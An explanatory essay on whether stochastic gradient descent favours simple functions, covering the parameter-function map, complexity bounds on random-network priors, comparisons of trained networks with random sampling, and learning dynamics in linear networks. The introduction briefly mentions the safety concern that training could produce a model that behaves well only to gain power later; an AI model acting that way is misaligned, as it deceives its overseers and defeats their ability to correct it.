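# Does stochastic gradient descent select simple functions? The arguments and what they leave undefined

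## Background: many functions fit the training data, and training returns one

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard method for training neural networks, the programs behind image classifiers and chatbots. It starts from random numbers and adjusts them slightly, a few training examples at a time, until the network's outputs match the examples. A large network can match its examples in an enormous number of ways, and most of them are useless on new data, but the one that training returns usually works. Many researchers explain this by saying that SGD selects simple functions. Writers on AI safety use the same explanation to argue about whether training could produce a model that behaves well only to gain power later. How far the explanation can be relied on depends on what "select" and "simple" mean, and both words have several meanings in the literature.

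### Networks, parameters and the functions they compute

A neural network that classifies things turns a list of numbers into a label. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) used a small one that takes seven inputs, each 0 or 1, passes them through two layers of 40 units each, and outputs a 0 or a 1. Every unit in these layers, called a ReLU, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The weights and constants are the network's parameters. This network has 2,001 of them if every unit has its own constant, while large language models have billions.

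Training needs a number for how wrong the network currently is, and that number is the loss. An SGD step works out, for each parameter, which direction of change would lower the loss on a small random batch of examples, and moves the parameter a little that way. The smallest useful case has two weights, no hidden layers, and one training example with inputs (1, 2) and target 1. The output is w₁ + 2w₂. For models like this one, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, write the step as

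new w = old w − η · e · x

where η is the step size, e the error (output minus target) and x the input. Start with both weights at zero. The output is 0 and the error is −1, so a step size of 0.1 moves the weights to (0.1, 0.2) and the output to 0.5. The next step gives (0.15, 0.3) and an output of 0.75. The weights close in on (0.2, 0.4), where the error is zero. Networks with hidden layers need more calculus to find the direction, but the step is the same kind of thing.

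Nothing in the formula measures simplicity. If SGD favours simple functions, it does so as a side effect of taking small steps down the loss surface, or of the shape of that surface.

The weights (1, 0) also give the right output on that one example, as does every other pair with w₁ + 2w₂ = 1. Each such pair is a perfect fit, meaning a parameter setting with no errors on the training data. The pairs agree on the input (1, 2) but disagree on others. On the input (1, 0), the weights (0.2, 0.4) give 0.2 and the weights (1, 0) give 1. The pairs therefore define different functions, where a function is the complete list of inputs and their outputs.

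Many parameter settings compute the same function. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, point out that in a ReLU network without biases, multiplying all the weights of one layer by the same positive number scales the output but leaves every classification the same. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, changes nothing. Some functions have far more settings than others. Valle Pérez and his co-authors call the mapping from settings to functions the parameter-function map. SGD changes the settings, but whether a network works on new data depends only on the function, so any claim about what SGD selects has to take this map into account.

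### Seven inputs and 2^64 perfect fits

A function of seven yes/no inputs is a table of 2^7 = 128 rows, one for each combination of inputs, with a 0 or a 1 in each row. There are 2^128 ways to fill the table, about 3 × 10^38. Valle Pérez and colleagues checked that their small network can express almost all of these functions.

Now suppose the training data is 64 of the 128 rows. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) reports this experiment with a deeper network on the same seven inputs. A function that fits perfectly must match those 64 rows but can output 0 or 1 on each of the other 64, so 2^64 functions (about 2 × 10^19) fit. On any unseen row, exactly half of them output 0 and half output 1. A learner that picked one of them uniformly at random would therefore learn nothing about the unseen rows from the training data. It would get 32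 of the 64 unseen rows right on average, and between 24 and 40 right in more than 95% of picks.

Mingard and his co-authors compared this uniform learner with networks trained to zero error on the same kind of data. The networks did much better than chance on targets with a simple pattern and poorly on very complex ones. The data gave the networks no more information than the uniform learner had, so something other than the data must have led the networks to one perfect fit over another.

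Whatever that something is, it cannot help on every target. Across all 2^64 ways the unseen half of the table could be filled in, every learner gets an average of 32 of the 64 unseen rows right, because its guess on each row is right in exactly half of them. (This is a small case of the "no free lunch" theorems.) A network that beats chance on some targets must therefore do worse than chance on others. A full explanation of why networks work on new data has to cover both which functions training tends to return and why the targets people care about are among them. The claim about SGD and simple functions addresses the first question, while the second requires an assumption about the world or the datasets.

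### The random-label experiment

Classical learning theory would explain the success of real networks if they were less free than the table suggests, for example if a network trained on photographs could reach only a modest set of well-behaved functions. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) illustrates the theory with a buyer who wants to sort mangoes into good and bad by colour and softness. If the buyer may only draw a straight line between the two groups, a line that sorts a large sample correctly will probably sort new mangoes correctly too, because straight lines are too inflexible to fit many labels by luck. This kind of flexibility is called capacity. The theory's central theorem guarantees that training error is a good guide to error on new data, given enough examples, exactly when the set of functions has finite capacity, and the guarantee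 gets stronger as the capacity gets smaller.

Zhang and his co-authors tested that hope in 2016 by replacing every label in CIFAR10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, with a random one. They trained ordinary networks on the result with unchanged settings, and the networks still fitted the labels, though these no longer had any relation to the photographs. The table gives the results for four networks trained without explicit regularisers, which are additions, such as a penalty on large weights, that practitioners use to discourage overfitting. All four networks reached 100% training accuracy on the real labels.

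| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, real labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| Small Alexnet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

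Guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy, so the last column shows chance performance. Random labels slowed training by only a small constant factor. On ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels without any tuning for that task. When the experimenters randomised only some labels, the networks still fitted the training set perfectly, and their test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

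Training fit the random labels, so the functions it can reach include ones that fit pure noise. They are not the small, inflexible set that the classical guarantee needs to be useful for networks like these. The explicit regularisers do not explain the networks' test accuracy either. The Inception network reached 85.75% without them and 89.05% with them, a modest gain.

People on every side of the dispute over SGD start from this result. It is compatible with a preference for simplicity, though it is sometimes taken as evidence against one. A learner that always returned the simplest perfect fit would also fit random labels, but it would return a complicated function because no simple function fits them. The experiment is evidence against a hard limit on which functions training can reach, but training could still favor some of those functions over others.

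The test results in the first column of accuracies range from about 51% to about 86%, even though all four networks have between one and two million parameters, were trained with SGD, and fit the real training labels perfectly. The two most accurate are convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors across the image. They scored 24 to 35 percentage points higher on new photographs than the other two. A network's design evidently has a large effect on which perfect fit training returns, at least on images.

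### Inductive bias

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method return one function rather than another when both fit the training data. This use of "bias" goes back at least to Tom Mitchell, whose 1980 definition, as quoted by Gordon and Desjardins, covers "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" other than consistency with the examples. The word is not a criticism here, since the uniform learner in the seven-input example has no bias and is useless.

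An inductive bias can restrict which functions are allowed, as when the mango buyer may only draw straight lines, or it can allow every function but make some far more likely than others. Given the random-label experiment, any bias that explains the success of large networks has to be mostly of the second kind. A simplicity bias is an inductive bias towards functions that score low on some stated measure of complexity. The choice of measure matters a good deal because the candidates differ.

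### Measures of simplicity

One family of measures uses the length of the description a function needs. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function, K(f), is the length of the shortest program that produces it, relative to a chosen programming language. The seven-input function "copy the first input" has a table of 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, which a line of code can print. A table filled in by coin flips almost always needs a program about as long as the table. No algorithm can compute K(f) in general, so researchers compress the string of outputs and measure the length of the result. They usually use Lempel-Ziv (LZ) complexity, which roughly counts the new patterns that appear as the string is read from start to end. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) adds the length of the description the data still needs once the rule is known, so a longer rule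 is better only if it shortens the description of the data by more than the rule's extra length.

Another family measures smoothness, or how much the output changes when the input changes a little. For yes/no inputs the usual quantity is sensitivity, the number of input bits that would change the output if flipped, averaged over all inputs. "Copy the first input" has a sensitivity of 1, since only one of the seven bits matters. The parity function, which outputs 1 when the number of yeses is odd, has the maximum sensitivity of 7, although a very short program can compute it, so a function can be simple by one family of measures and complex by the other. For inputs that vary continuously, researchers often break the function into waves and look at their frequencies. A jagged boundary requires higher frequencies than a gentle slope. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and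 colleagues, 2025) uses a substitute that takes less computation, the total rise and fall of the output along a straight line between two training examples.

A third candidate is the size of the parameters. The norm of a set of weights is the square root of the sum of their squares. In the two-weight example, (0.2, 0.4) has a norm of about 0.45 and (1, 0) has a norm of 1, so by this measure the first is simpler. The rank of a layer is the number of independent directions in its weights. A layer of 40 units with rank 1 passes on 40 multiples of a single number. Small norm is the easiest kind of simplicity to prove theorems about, but Zhang and colleagues found it a poor guide to performance. They fitted handwritten digits with a linear method that returns the perfect fit of smallest norm. When they preprocessed the images, that norm rose from about 220 to 390, but the test error fell from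 1.2% to 0.6%.

The last measure, flatness, is how slowly the loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. If one of the inputs is zero in every training example, its weights can take any value without affecting the loss, so the loss is perfectly flat in those directions. Intuitively, flatness is connected to simplicity because parameters in a flat region can be stated in fewer digits without raising the loss much. Valle Pérez and his co-authors note that flatness can change even when the function doesn't. In a ReLU network, one can multiply a layer's weights and constants by ten and divide the next layer's weights by ten. The function stays the same, but the loss becomes steeper in some directions and flatter in others. Flatness therefore needs some further convention before it can be used to judge whether a function is simple.

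### Three readings of "selects"

Recent papers disagree about what simplicity bias is a property of. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025), summarizing earlier work, describes a tendency to prefer simple functions "even before training", which would make SGD irrelevant to it. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) says that networks favour simpler hypotheses when more complex ones fit the data equally well, but leaves the cause open. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) attributes the tendency to the dynamics of learning. The sentence "SGD selects simple functions" therefore has at least three readings, and evidence for one often does not support the others.

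On the sampling reading, the parameter settings for simple functions take up vastly more of parameter space than the settings for complicated ones, so almost any search that stops at a perfect fit will stop at a simple function. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) defends a view of this kind, in which SGD behaves, to a first approximation, as if it drew parameters at random and kept a setting that fits. Strictly speaking, under this view the architecture selects simple functions, through the parameter-function map, and SGD is just an efficient way of finding a perfect fit.

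On the ordering reading, SGD reaches simple functions first. A network passes through many functions on its way to a perfect fit, and it may learn simple patterns before intricate ones. The time-series paper cites work in which transformers, the design behind today's language models, typically learn low-order interactions before higher-order ones. In text, a low-order regularity might be how common each word is, and a higher-order one how several words constrain each other. This reading describes the course of training, and it has implications for the final function only if training stops before the network learns the later patterns, or if the early patterns leave too little error for the later ones to correct.

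On the tie-breaking reading, SGD favours simple functions among those that fit the training data perfectly. Papers call this implicit regularisation because the preference comes from the optimiser and not from a penalty in the training objective. In the two-weight example, every step adds a multiple of the training input (1, 2) to the weights, so weights that start at zero are always multiples of (1, 2). The only such multiple that fits is (0.2, 0.4), which is also the perfect fit with the smallest norm. Zhang and his co-authors show that the same holds for linear models in general when training starts from zero. The result depends on the starting point. From (3, 0), the same rule ends at (2.6, −0.8), which fits just as well but has a norm about six times as large. According to the 2026 paper on polynomials, proofs of this sort hold largely in restricted settings and do not extend directly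 to deep networks.

All three explanations could be true of the same network, but they make different predictions. If most parameter settings that fit the data already give simple functions, then performance on new data should stay roughly the same when SGD is replaced with Guess and Check, which draws parameters at random until a setting fits and takes no gradient steps. If SGD favors simple functions among those that fit, performance should drop. Peleg and Hein designed their experiments around this comparison. If training merely reaches simple functions before complex ones, the relevant test is to vary when training stops.

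Sterkenburg and colleagues take a fourth position and question the claim itself. They argue that the classical theory justified the word "simple" with a theorem about whole sets of functions. The newer accounts apply the word to single functions, whose simplicity depends on the language used to describe them, and they know of no comparable theorem that ties this kind of simplicity to success on new data. In their view, the newer accounts rely on the word where the classical theory relied on the theorem. The following sections cover the three earlier readings and then this charge of vagueness, beginning with the view that the architecture supplies the bias.

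## The view that the architecture supplies the bias and training only samples from it

If SGD were the reason that networks generalise, replacing it with another training method should make them generalise much worse, and mostly it doesn't. In 2018 Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues pointed to experiments in which plain gradient descent, which uses the whole training set at every step and so lacks SGD's randomness, came within a few percentage points of SGD on new data. Methods that use no gradients have also produced networks that generalise. Valle-Pérez and colleagues concluded that the bias comes mainly from the map from parameters to functions, which all these methods share. Valle-Pérez, Chris Mingard, Joar Skalse and Ard Louis, all then at Oxford, later built the most developed case for the sampling reading, in which the architecture makes simple functions common and training finds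 whatever is common.

### How often random parameters give each function

Write θ for a complete setting of the parameters and M for the parameter-function map, so that M(θ) is the function the network computes with that setting. Next choose a distribution P_par(θ) for drawing parameters at random, normally the bell curve from which practitioners draw a network's starting weights. The prior over functions is then

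P(f) = ∫ 1[M(θ) = f] · P_par(θ) dθ

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. The integral adds up the probability of every setting that computes f, so P(f) is the share of random, untrained networks that compute f.

One can work out part of P(f) by hand for a network with no hidden layers. Suppose the network has seven yes/no inputs, seven weights and no constant, and outputs 1 when the weighted sum is positive and 0 otherwise. It outputs 0 on all 128 possible inputs exactly when none of the weights is positive. If each weight is as likely to be negative as positive, this has probability 1/2^7, or 1/128. A uniform choice among the 2^128 possible tables would give the all-zero table with probability 1/2^128. The probabilities differ because just seven random numbers determine all 128 outputs. Mingard and colleagues cite a more general proof that, for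 such networks, every possible number of 1s in the table is equally likely, although far more tables have about 64 of them than have two or three. The cited work also showed that this bias gets stronger with every added layer in infinitely wide ReLU networks.

Networks with hidden layers require sampling. Valle Pérez and colleagues drew parameters for their seven-input network up to 10^10 times and counted how often each function came up. If all functions had been equally likely, practically none would have come up twice. Instead, the frequencies differed by as many orders of magnitude as the sample could register. The probability of the function at rank r, counting from the most common, was close to 1/(r · ln 2^128), a formula with no adjustable parameters. By this formula, the most common function turns up about once in 89 draws and the thousandth about once in 89,000. If the formula holds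 for all 2^128 functions, their probabilities span some 39 orders of magnitude, although 10^10 draws can confirm only the first ten or so. Drawing the parameters from a different distribution hardly changed the relation between rank and probability.

### From the prior to the trained network

Training data S enters through Bayes' rule:

P_B(f|S) = P(S|f) · P(f) / P(S)

Here P(S|f) is 1 if f gives every training example its correct label and 0 otherwise, and P(S) is the total prior probability of the functions that do. The data rules out some functions and multiplies the probabilities of the rest by the same factor, so if one perfect fit was a million times as likely as another before the data, it is still a million times as likely afterwards. The posterior P_B(f|S) is also the distribution of functions that Guess and Check would return.

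Real training starts from random parameters θ₀ and moves them to some final setting θ₁. The probability that it ends at f is

P_SGD(f|S) = ∫∫ 1[M(θ₁) = f] · P_SGD(θ₁|θ₀, S) · P_par(θ₀) dθ₀ dθ₁

where the middle factor is the probability that SGD, started at θ₀, has reached θ₁ at the end of its first pass through the data with no errors. In effect the formula measures how many starting points lead to f, while P_B(f|S) measures how many settings already compute it. There is no general reason for the two to agree. The Oxford group's central claim is that for neural networks they nearly do, which would put almost all of the inductive bias in P(f), where SGD has no part in it.

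### The bound on P(f) and the charge that it is empty

P(f) is only a list of frequencies. To connect it with simplicity, Valle Pérez and colleagues used a result from algorithmic information theory, the study of how short a program can produce a given output. Leonid Levin proved the original version of this result in 1974.

Suppose the parameters can take only finitely many values, as on any real computer. A standard method in coding theory gives each function a codeword of at most log₂(1/P(f)) + 1 bits, so that common functions get short codewords and rare ones get long ones. Now consider a program that contains a description of the map M. It runs through every parameter setting, tallies how often each function occurs, builds the code from the tallies, and looks up the function that belongs to a given codeword. The program would be hopelessly slow, but Kolmogorov complexity counts only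 length, and its length is that of the codeword plus a constant c for everything else. Hence K(f) ≤ log₂(1/P(f)) + c, which rearranges to P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c). Since K(f) is not computable, the version for practical use is

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K(f) now stands for a computable estimate, and a and b depend on the map but not on f. With a = 1 and b = 20, for example, a function of complexity 100 could not have a probability above 2^−80. The result needs a map that is much simpler to describe than the functions it produces, and one that sends many settings to the same function.

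The bound is an upper limit on probability, so it rules out common complex functions but allows simple functions to be rare. Parity is probably a rare simple function, because it has a short program but the highest possible sensitivity, and random ReLU networks mostly compute functions with low sensitivity. A companion result shows that most of the probability mass lies close to the bound. A function drawn at random will therefore usually be about as common as its complexity allows, but a simple function chosen in advance may be rarer.

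A more serious objection is that nothing in the derivation is specific to neural networks. It works for any map with a short description, including one that can produce only constant functions and one that makes all functions equally likely. Under the second map, every seven-input function has probability 2^−128, none needs much more than 128 bits to write down, and the bound holds even though there is no bias. The Oxford group concede in both papers that the bound describes the form a bias would take but doesn't prove that a given map is biased.

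A stronger form of the objection is that a common function has a short description here because the code was built to give common functions short codewords. Calling the function simple then only repeats that it is common, and "networks favour simple functions" means only "networks favour the functions they favour". Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written about whether AI systems would scheme, calls this trivial simplicity. The constant c is a further problem for small examples. A 128-bit table is as long as 16 characters of program text, and any ordinary program that simulates a network is longer than that. So c probably exceeds K(f), in which case the bound requires only that P(f) stay below some number greater than 1.

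Valle Pérez and his co-authors measured each function's complexity by applying a Lempel-Ziv algorithm to the 128 characters of its table. The algorithm uses neither the network nor P(f), so nothing in its construction makes common tables compress well. Yet in a sample of 10^8 draws, all the high-probability functions had low LZ complexity. The same pattern appeared when they measured each function by the size of the smallest logical expression for it, and with two measures related to sensitivity. In a larger test, a four-layer convolutional network with random parameters labelled 1,000 photographs from CIFAR10. They measured the complexity of each labelling by the critical sample ratio, the share of images so close to a decision boundary that a small change to the image would flip the label. Again, the more probable labellings were less complex.

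This answers the charge of emptiness for the functions the experiments could reach. The claim that random networks mostly compute compressible tables could have turned out false, and it is largely false for some networks described below. But the experiments counted a function only if it came up more than once in 10^8 draws, so the evidence covers only functions at least thirty orders of magnitude more common than average. It shows that very common functions are simple. An explanation of generalisation also needs something closer to the converse, that the simple functions behind real data are common, and there is less evidence for that. The complexity measures also disagreed on some functions, and Valle Pérez and his co-authors left open which one best captures the regularities of real data.

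### Prior mass and the number of examples

We can show why P(f) matters for learning without using the word "simple". Suppose the true function has prior probability p, and a learner draws random parameters until they fit m training examples. Call a function bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of new inputs. Any given bad function fits all m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, so the bad functions that fit them all have a combined prior of at most (1 − ε)^m on average. The true function always fits them, and its prior is p. The chance that the learner returns a bad function is therefore at most (1 − ε)^m / p.

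Berchenko (2024), in *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning*, proves a theorem along these lines. His version first shows that the learner needs on the order of 1/p draws, then adds up the chance that a bad function gets through on any of them. To keep the probability of failure below δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ (ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples. With p = 2^−40, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 this is (27.7 + 4.6) / 0.05, or about 650. The classical bound for a finite class gives the same answer for a learner that can choose among only 2^40 functions. A function with a prior of 2^−40 is thus no harder to learn, as far as this guarantee goes, than if the learner had been limited to 2^40 candidates, however many more it can actually express.

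Berchenko's learner builds random logical circuits, which join inputs or their negations with AND and OR gates. A function that needs L gates on n inputs has a prior probability of at least ¼ · (8n)^−L. For black-and-white images of 784 pixels and a rule with three gates, such as "A and B, or C and not D", the bound is about 2^−40, and 650 labelled images would be enough to learn the rule to 95% accuracy with 99% confidence. There are 2^(2^784) ways to label all the possible images, and a learner with a uniform prior over those labellings would need more examples than there are possible images.

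The calculation does not depend on the idea that a three-gate rule is simple. Even if "simple" meant only "common among random networks", knowing that a target is common would still be useful, because common targets take few examples to learn. But the calculation provides no reason to think that the targets people care about have a large prior probability.

Valle Pérez and colleagues found a way to check this without knowing the target. Their bound replaces p with P(U), the combined prior of all the functions that fit the training data:

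−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1)

Here ε is the learner's average error over repeated runs. P(U) is at least p, and one can estimate it from the architecture and the training set. The resulting bounds for CIFAR10 and for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, were fairly tight and rose and fell with the networks' actual errors. Both the bounds and the errors rose when the experimenters randomised more of the training labels.

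Both guarantees apply only to a learner that samples at random. To apply their guarantee to ordinary training, Valle Pérez and his co-authors assumed that SGD samples nearly uniformly from the parameter settings that have zero training error, an assumption they called informal.

### Comparing trained networks with random draws

In 2020 Mingard and colleagues tested that assumption by estimating P_SGD(f|S) and P_B(f|S) separately. No one can record what a network does on every possible image, so they identified each function by the labels it gave to a small test set. In the main experiment, networks learned to tell even digits from odd ones, with 10,000 MNIST images for training and 100 for testing. Each function was therefore a string of 100 zeros and ones, and about 10^30 such strings were compatible with perfect training accuracy.

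To estimate P_SGD, they repeatedly trained a network from fresh random parameters, stopped when it first made no errors on the training set, and recorded its 100 test labels. They trained between 10^4 and 10^6 networks for each setting. They could not use Guess and Check to estimate the other distribution, because a random network has practically no chance of getting 10,000 labels right.

They got around this with a property of very wide networks. The output of such a network is a sum of contributions from its hidden units. When the weights are random and there are many units, this sum follows a bell curve, by the central limit theorem. The outputs for several images follow a joint bell curve, whose correlations depend on the architecture and on how similar the images are. A distribution over functions with this property is called a Gaussian process. Textbook formulas give the distribution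 of some of its values once others are known, so one can fix the outputs on the training images and draw outputs for the test images directly, without drawing any networks.

The two distributions agreed closely. If all perfect fits were equally likely, each would have a probability of 10^−30, but the same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability in both distributions. The two probabilities for a given function typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The two samples, of a million draws each, had 913 functions in common, and these made up 97.70% of the probability for SGD and 99.96% for the Gaussian process. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. A uniformly chosen function would almost never do as well, since only about one in 10^25 of the possible functions makes three errors or fewer on the 100 test images.

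Mingard and his co-authors repeated the comparison with four variants of SGD (Adam, Adagrad, Adadelta and RMSprop). They also tried convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, a recurrent network on film reviews, and a small network on radar measurements of the upper atmosphere. The correlation held in every case, though it was weaker in some. In another test, they gave a convolutional network max-pooling, a step that keeps only the strongest response in each small patch of an image. This raised the probability of the best function they found under both training and random sampling, as one would expect if design changes work through the prior.

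There is some reason for caution about the agreement between SGD and random sampling. Mingard and his co-authors found that the chance of an error varied greatly from one test image to another, and that errors on different images were roughly independent. The probability of a string of labels is then roughly the product of 100 separate probabilities, most of them close to certainty. If ten of the images are ambiguous, and each has about the same chance of error under both methods, then the 1,024 ways of labelling those ten will automatically have similar probabilities under both. Agreement on hundreds of functions may therefore reflect agreement on a handful of hard digits. This is still evidence that the two methods treat unseen images alike, but they had limited room to differ, because the hundred test images were much like the training images and both methods were about 98% accurate.

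The Gaussian process also differs from Guess and Check in two important ways. First, it describes an infinitely wide network, while the actual networks had 1,024 units in each hidden layer. Earlier tests had found the approximation to the prior accurate at finite widths, but Mingard and his co-authors cite another study that found larger differences between trained networks and random sampling when it did not rely on infinite width. Second, in the runs with the closest match, the Gaussian process was fitted to outputs of +1 and −1, which is stricter than getting each label right. For cross-entropy, the loss function most people use in classification, Mingard and his co-authors could impose the correct condition only through a further approximation. The match was looser in those runs, and they suspect that this approximation was the cause.

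### The differences the authors concede

Mingard and colleagues claim agreement only "to first order", and they report several departures from it. With Adam and cross-entropy loss, the average error on MNIST rose from 1.13% to 2.67% as they increased the batch size, the number of examples per step, from 32 to 512. Quadrupling the step size at the largest batch size lowered the error to 2.14%. With squared-error loss, larger batches did better. The optimisers also fell into two groups. Adam and Adagrad gave very similar distributions to each other, and RMSprop and Adadelta did too.

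These effects are tiny on a scale of thirty orders of magnitude, but an engineer would care about one that more than doubles the number of errors. The paper separates the question of why networks with so much freedom generalise at all from the question of how to make a network that already generalises do better. It answers the first with the prior and leaves the second partly to the optimiser. The distinction is reasonable, but it limits what the result can be used for. If SGD prefers one of two well-performing functions by ten to one, that preference may decide which one training returns, yet the experiment would count it as agreement.

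The gap was larger when they randomised 20% of the training labels. The trained networks averaged 13.4% test error, against 5.80% for the Gaussian process. The functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 99.3% of the Gaussian process's probability but only 24.3% of SGD's. Training still found nearly all the functions that random sampling favoured, but most runs ended at functions that random sampling rarely produced. SGD was clearly not sampling from the posterior here, and it did worse than a sampler would have.

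The explanation from Mingard and his co-authors also accounts for the cases where SGD and random sampling agree. They picture each function as occupying a region of parameter space. If one region is many orders of magnitude larger than another, more starting points will lead into it under almost any search method. With clean labels, the regions differ that much. Noisy labels rule out the simplest functions, and the remaining regions are closer in size, so other properties of the optimiser begin to matter. They compare this with RNA evolution, where the shapes that evolution finds first tend to be those produced by the most genetic sequences. They present this as a heuristic argument, not a proof. If it is right, SGD should resemble random sampling only where the prior gives some perfect fits far more probability than others.

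### Weakening the bias on purpose

All of this evidence was correlational. Random ReLU networks have a simplicity bias and trained ones generalise, but some other property might have been the reason they do. In their 2025 paper, Mingard and colleagues describe this as the weakness of the earlier work, including their own, because no one had found a way to change the bias substantially and measure the effect.

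They found one in networks whose units use tanh, an S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. What such a network computes at the start depends on the spread of its initial weights. If the weights are small, each layer shrinks the difference between two similar inputs, and the outputs end up similar. This is the ordered regime. If the weights are large, each layer magnifies small differences, and after enough layers two inputs that differ in a single bit can produce unrelated outputs. This is the chaotic regime, in which a random network's table looks much more like a series of coin flips. ReLU networks have no chaotic regime, which is why the bias had been so hard to shift. (Later work alters it by a different route, letting the network learn the shape of the curve itself.)

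The networks that learned from 64 of the 128 rows had ten layers of 40 units, and their initial weights had a standard deviation of 1 or 8. The experimenters trained each kind from 1,000 starting points. On simple targets, the networks with the larger initial weights made far more errors on the unseen rows. They usually learned functions more complex than the target, while the function the other networks learned most often was usually simpler than the target. On very complex targets, both kinds did badly.

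Surprisingly, the network with large weights still had a strong simplicity bias by ordinary standards. Its simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. To see why this was not enough, one has to count functions as well as weigh them. There are roughly 2^K functions of complexity K, since each additional bit of description doubles the number of possible descriptions. If the prior of each one falls as 2^−K, the total prior at complexity K is about

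2^K × 2^−K = 1

up to a constant, so a random network is as likely to compute a function of complexity 30 as one of complexity 100. The network with small weights behaved almost exactly like this. Its total prior was nearly flat across complexities.

If the prior falls only slightly more slowly, complex functions become more likely as a group than simple ones. Suppose it falls as 2^(−0.8K). A function of complexity 20 is then 2^80 times as likely as a function of complexity 120. But there are 2^100 times as many functions of complexity 120, so as a group they are 2^20, or about a million, times as likely. Training data rules out most of them, but there are so many that some will fit the examples by luck and get everything else wrong. A prior can therefore strongly favour any one simple function over any one complex function and still leave a learner that overfits.

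The 2025 paper also tests the sampling reading more directly. A function with error ε on the whole table fits m random rows with probability about (1 − ε)^m. Mingard and his co-authors multiplied this by the measured prior at each complexity to predict how complex the functions found by training should be. To make the calculation feasible, they used only the five most accurate functions they had found at each complexity. The predictions used no information about SGD, yet they captured the main trends for both networks across three targets and several training-set sizes. In a related setup, Gaussian-process calculations for infinite width also closely matched trained networks with only 40 units per layer, so the reliance on very wide networks seems harmless, at least on this problem.

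On MNIST and CIFAR10, fully connected tanh networks also performed worse with larger initial weights or more layers. On MNIST, larger initial weights shifted the prior towards functions with more inputs near a decision boundary. The gap between the networks narrowed when some of the training labels were random, as it had for the complex seven-input targets. These networks were too large for the full calculation, so the evidence here is that they behaved like the small ones.

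This is the group's best evidence that the prior matters, because here they changed the bias and generalisation changed with it. It is weaker evidence that SGD contributes nothing, because larger initial weights change the starting point of training and the gradients that SGD follows, as well as the prior. A network that starts at a jagged function and moves only as far as it must to fit 64 rows would probably end at a jagged function too, whether or not SGD resembles random sampling. The successful predictions of complexity count against this alternative, but they group together all functions of the same complexity, so they cannot show whether SGD prefers some of those functions to others.

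Mingard and colleagues still think the optimiser matters in the systems people now use. A Gaussian process fixes how similar any two inputs are before any labels are used. A real network can do feature learning, which means its hidden layers change during training to pick out patterns useful for the task. They think SGD probably makes this possible, and that feature learning helps explain why deep networks outperform other methods on large datasets. They also attribute much of the recent progress in foundation models, which are large general-purpose models trained on very broad data, to the optimiser's biases.

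## The view that gradient descent learns simple functions before complex ones

Guess and Check either keeps a parameter setting or discards it, so it has no intermediate stages. Gradient descent passes through a long series of functions before it fits the data perfectly, and in many experiments the early functions were simpler than the later ones. For one kind of network, researchers have calculated the whole series exactly and can explain why the functions appear in that order.

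### A linear network with two layers

One example is a network with three inputs and three outputs, where the correct outputs are 4 times the first input, 2 times the second and 1 times the third. The inputs are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. The network has a hidden layer whose units pass on their weighted sums unchanged, without a ReLU. It can therefore compute only linear functions, with or without the hidden layer, but the hidden layer changes how it learns.

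In the simplest case, the signal from each input to its output passes through two weights, u and v, so the network multiplies that input by σ = uv. If the correct multiplier is s, very small gradient steps change the weights at the rates

du/dt = (s − uv) · v  and  dv/dt = (s − uv) · u

Each rate contains the other weight as a factor. When both weights are close to zero they barely move, however large the error. If they start out equal they stay equal, and their product follows

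dσ/dt = 2σ(s − σ)

The same equation describes a population that grows exponentially until it nears a limit. Here the initial growth rate is 2s and the limit is s. The time to learn a multiplier is therefore proportional to 1/s, apart from a logarithm that depends on the starting size. For s = 4, 2 and 1, the relative times are 1, 2 and 4. The table shows the three multipliers over time when each starts at one millionth. The loss is half the sum of the squared gaps between the multipliers and their targets.

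| Time | Target 4 | Target 2 | Target 1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.50 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.49 |
| 2.5 | 3.97 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 2.46 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 1.99 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The loss drops three times, to about 2.5, to about 0.5 and then to zero, and it flattens out before each drop. Smaller starting weights make the flat stretches longer. During each flat stretch, the parameters are near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some directions. At the first saddle point, all the weights are zero. At the second, the first multiplier is 4 and the weights for the other two multipliers are zero.

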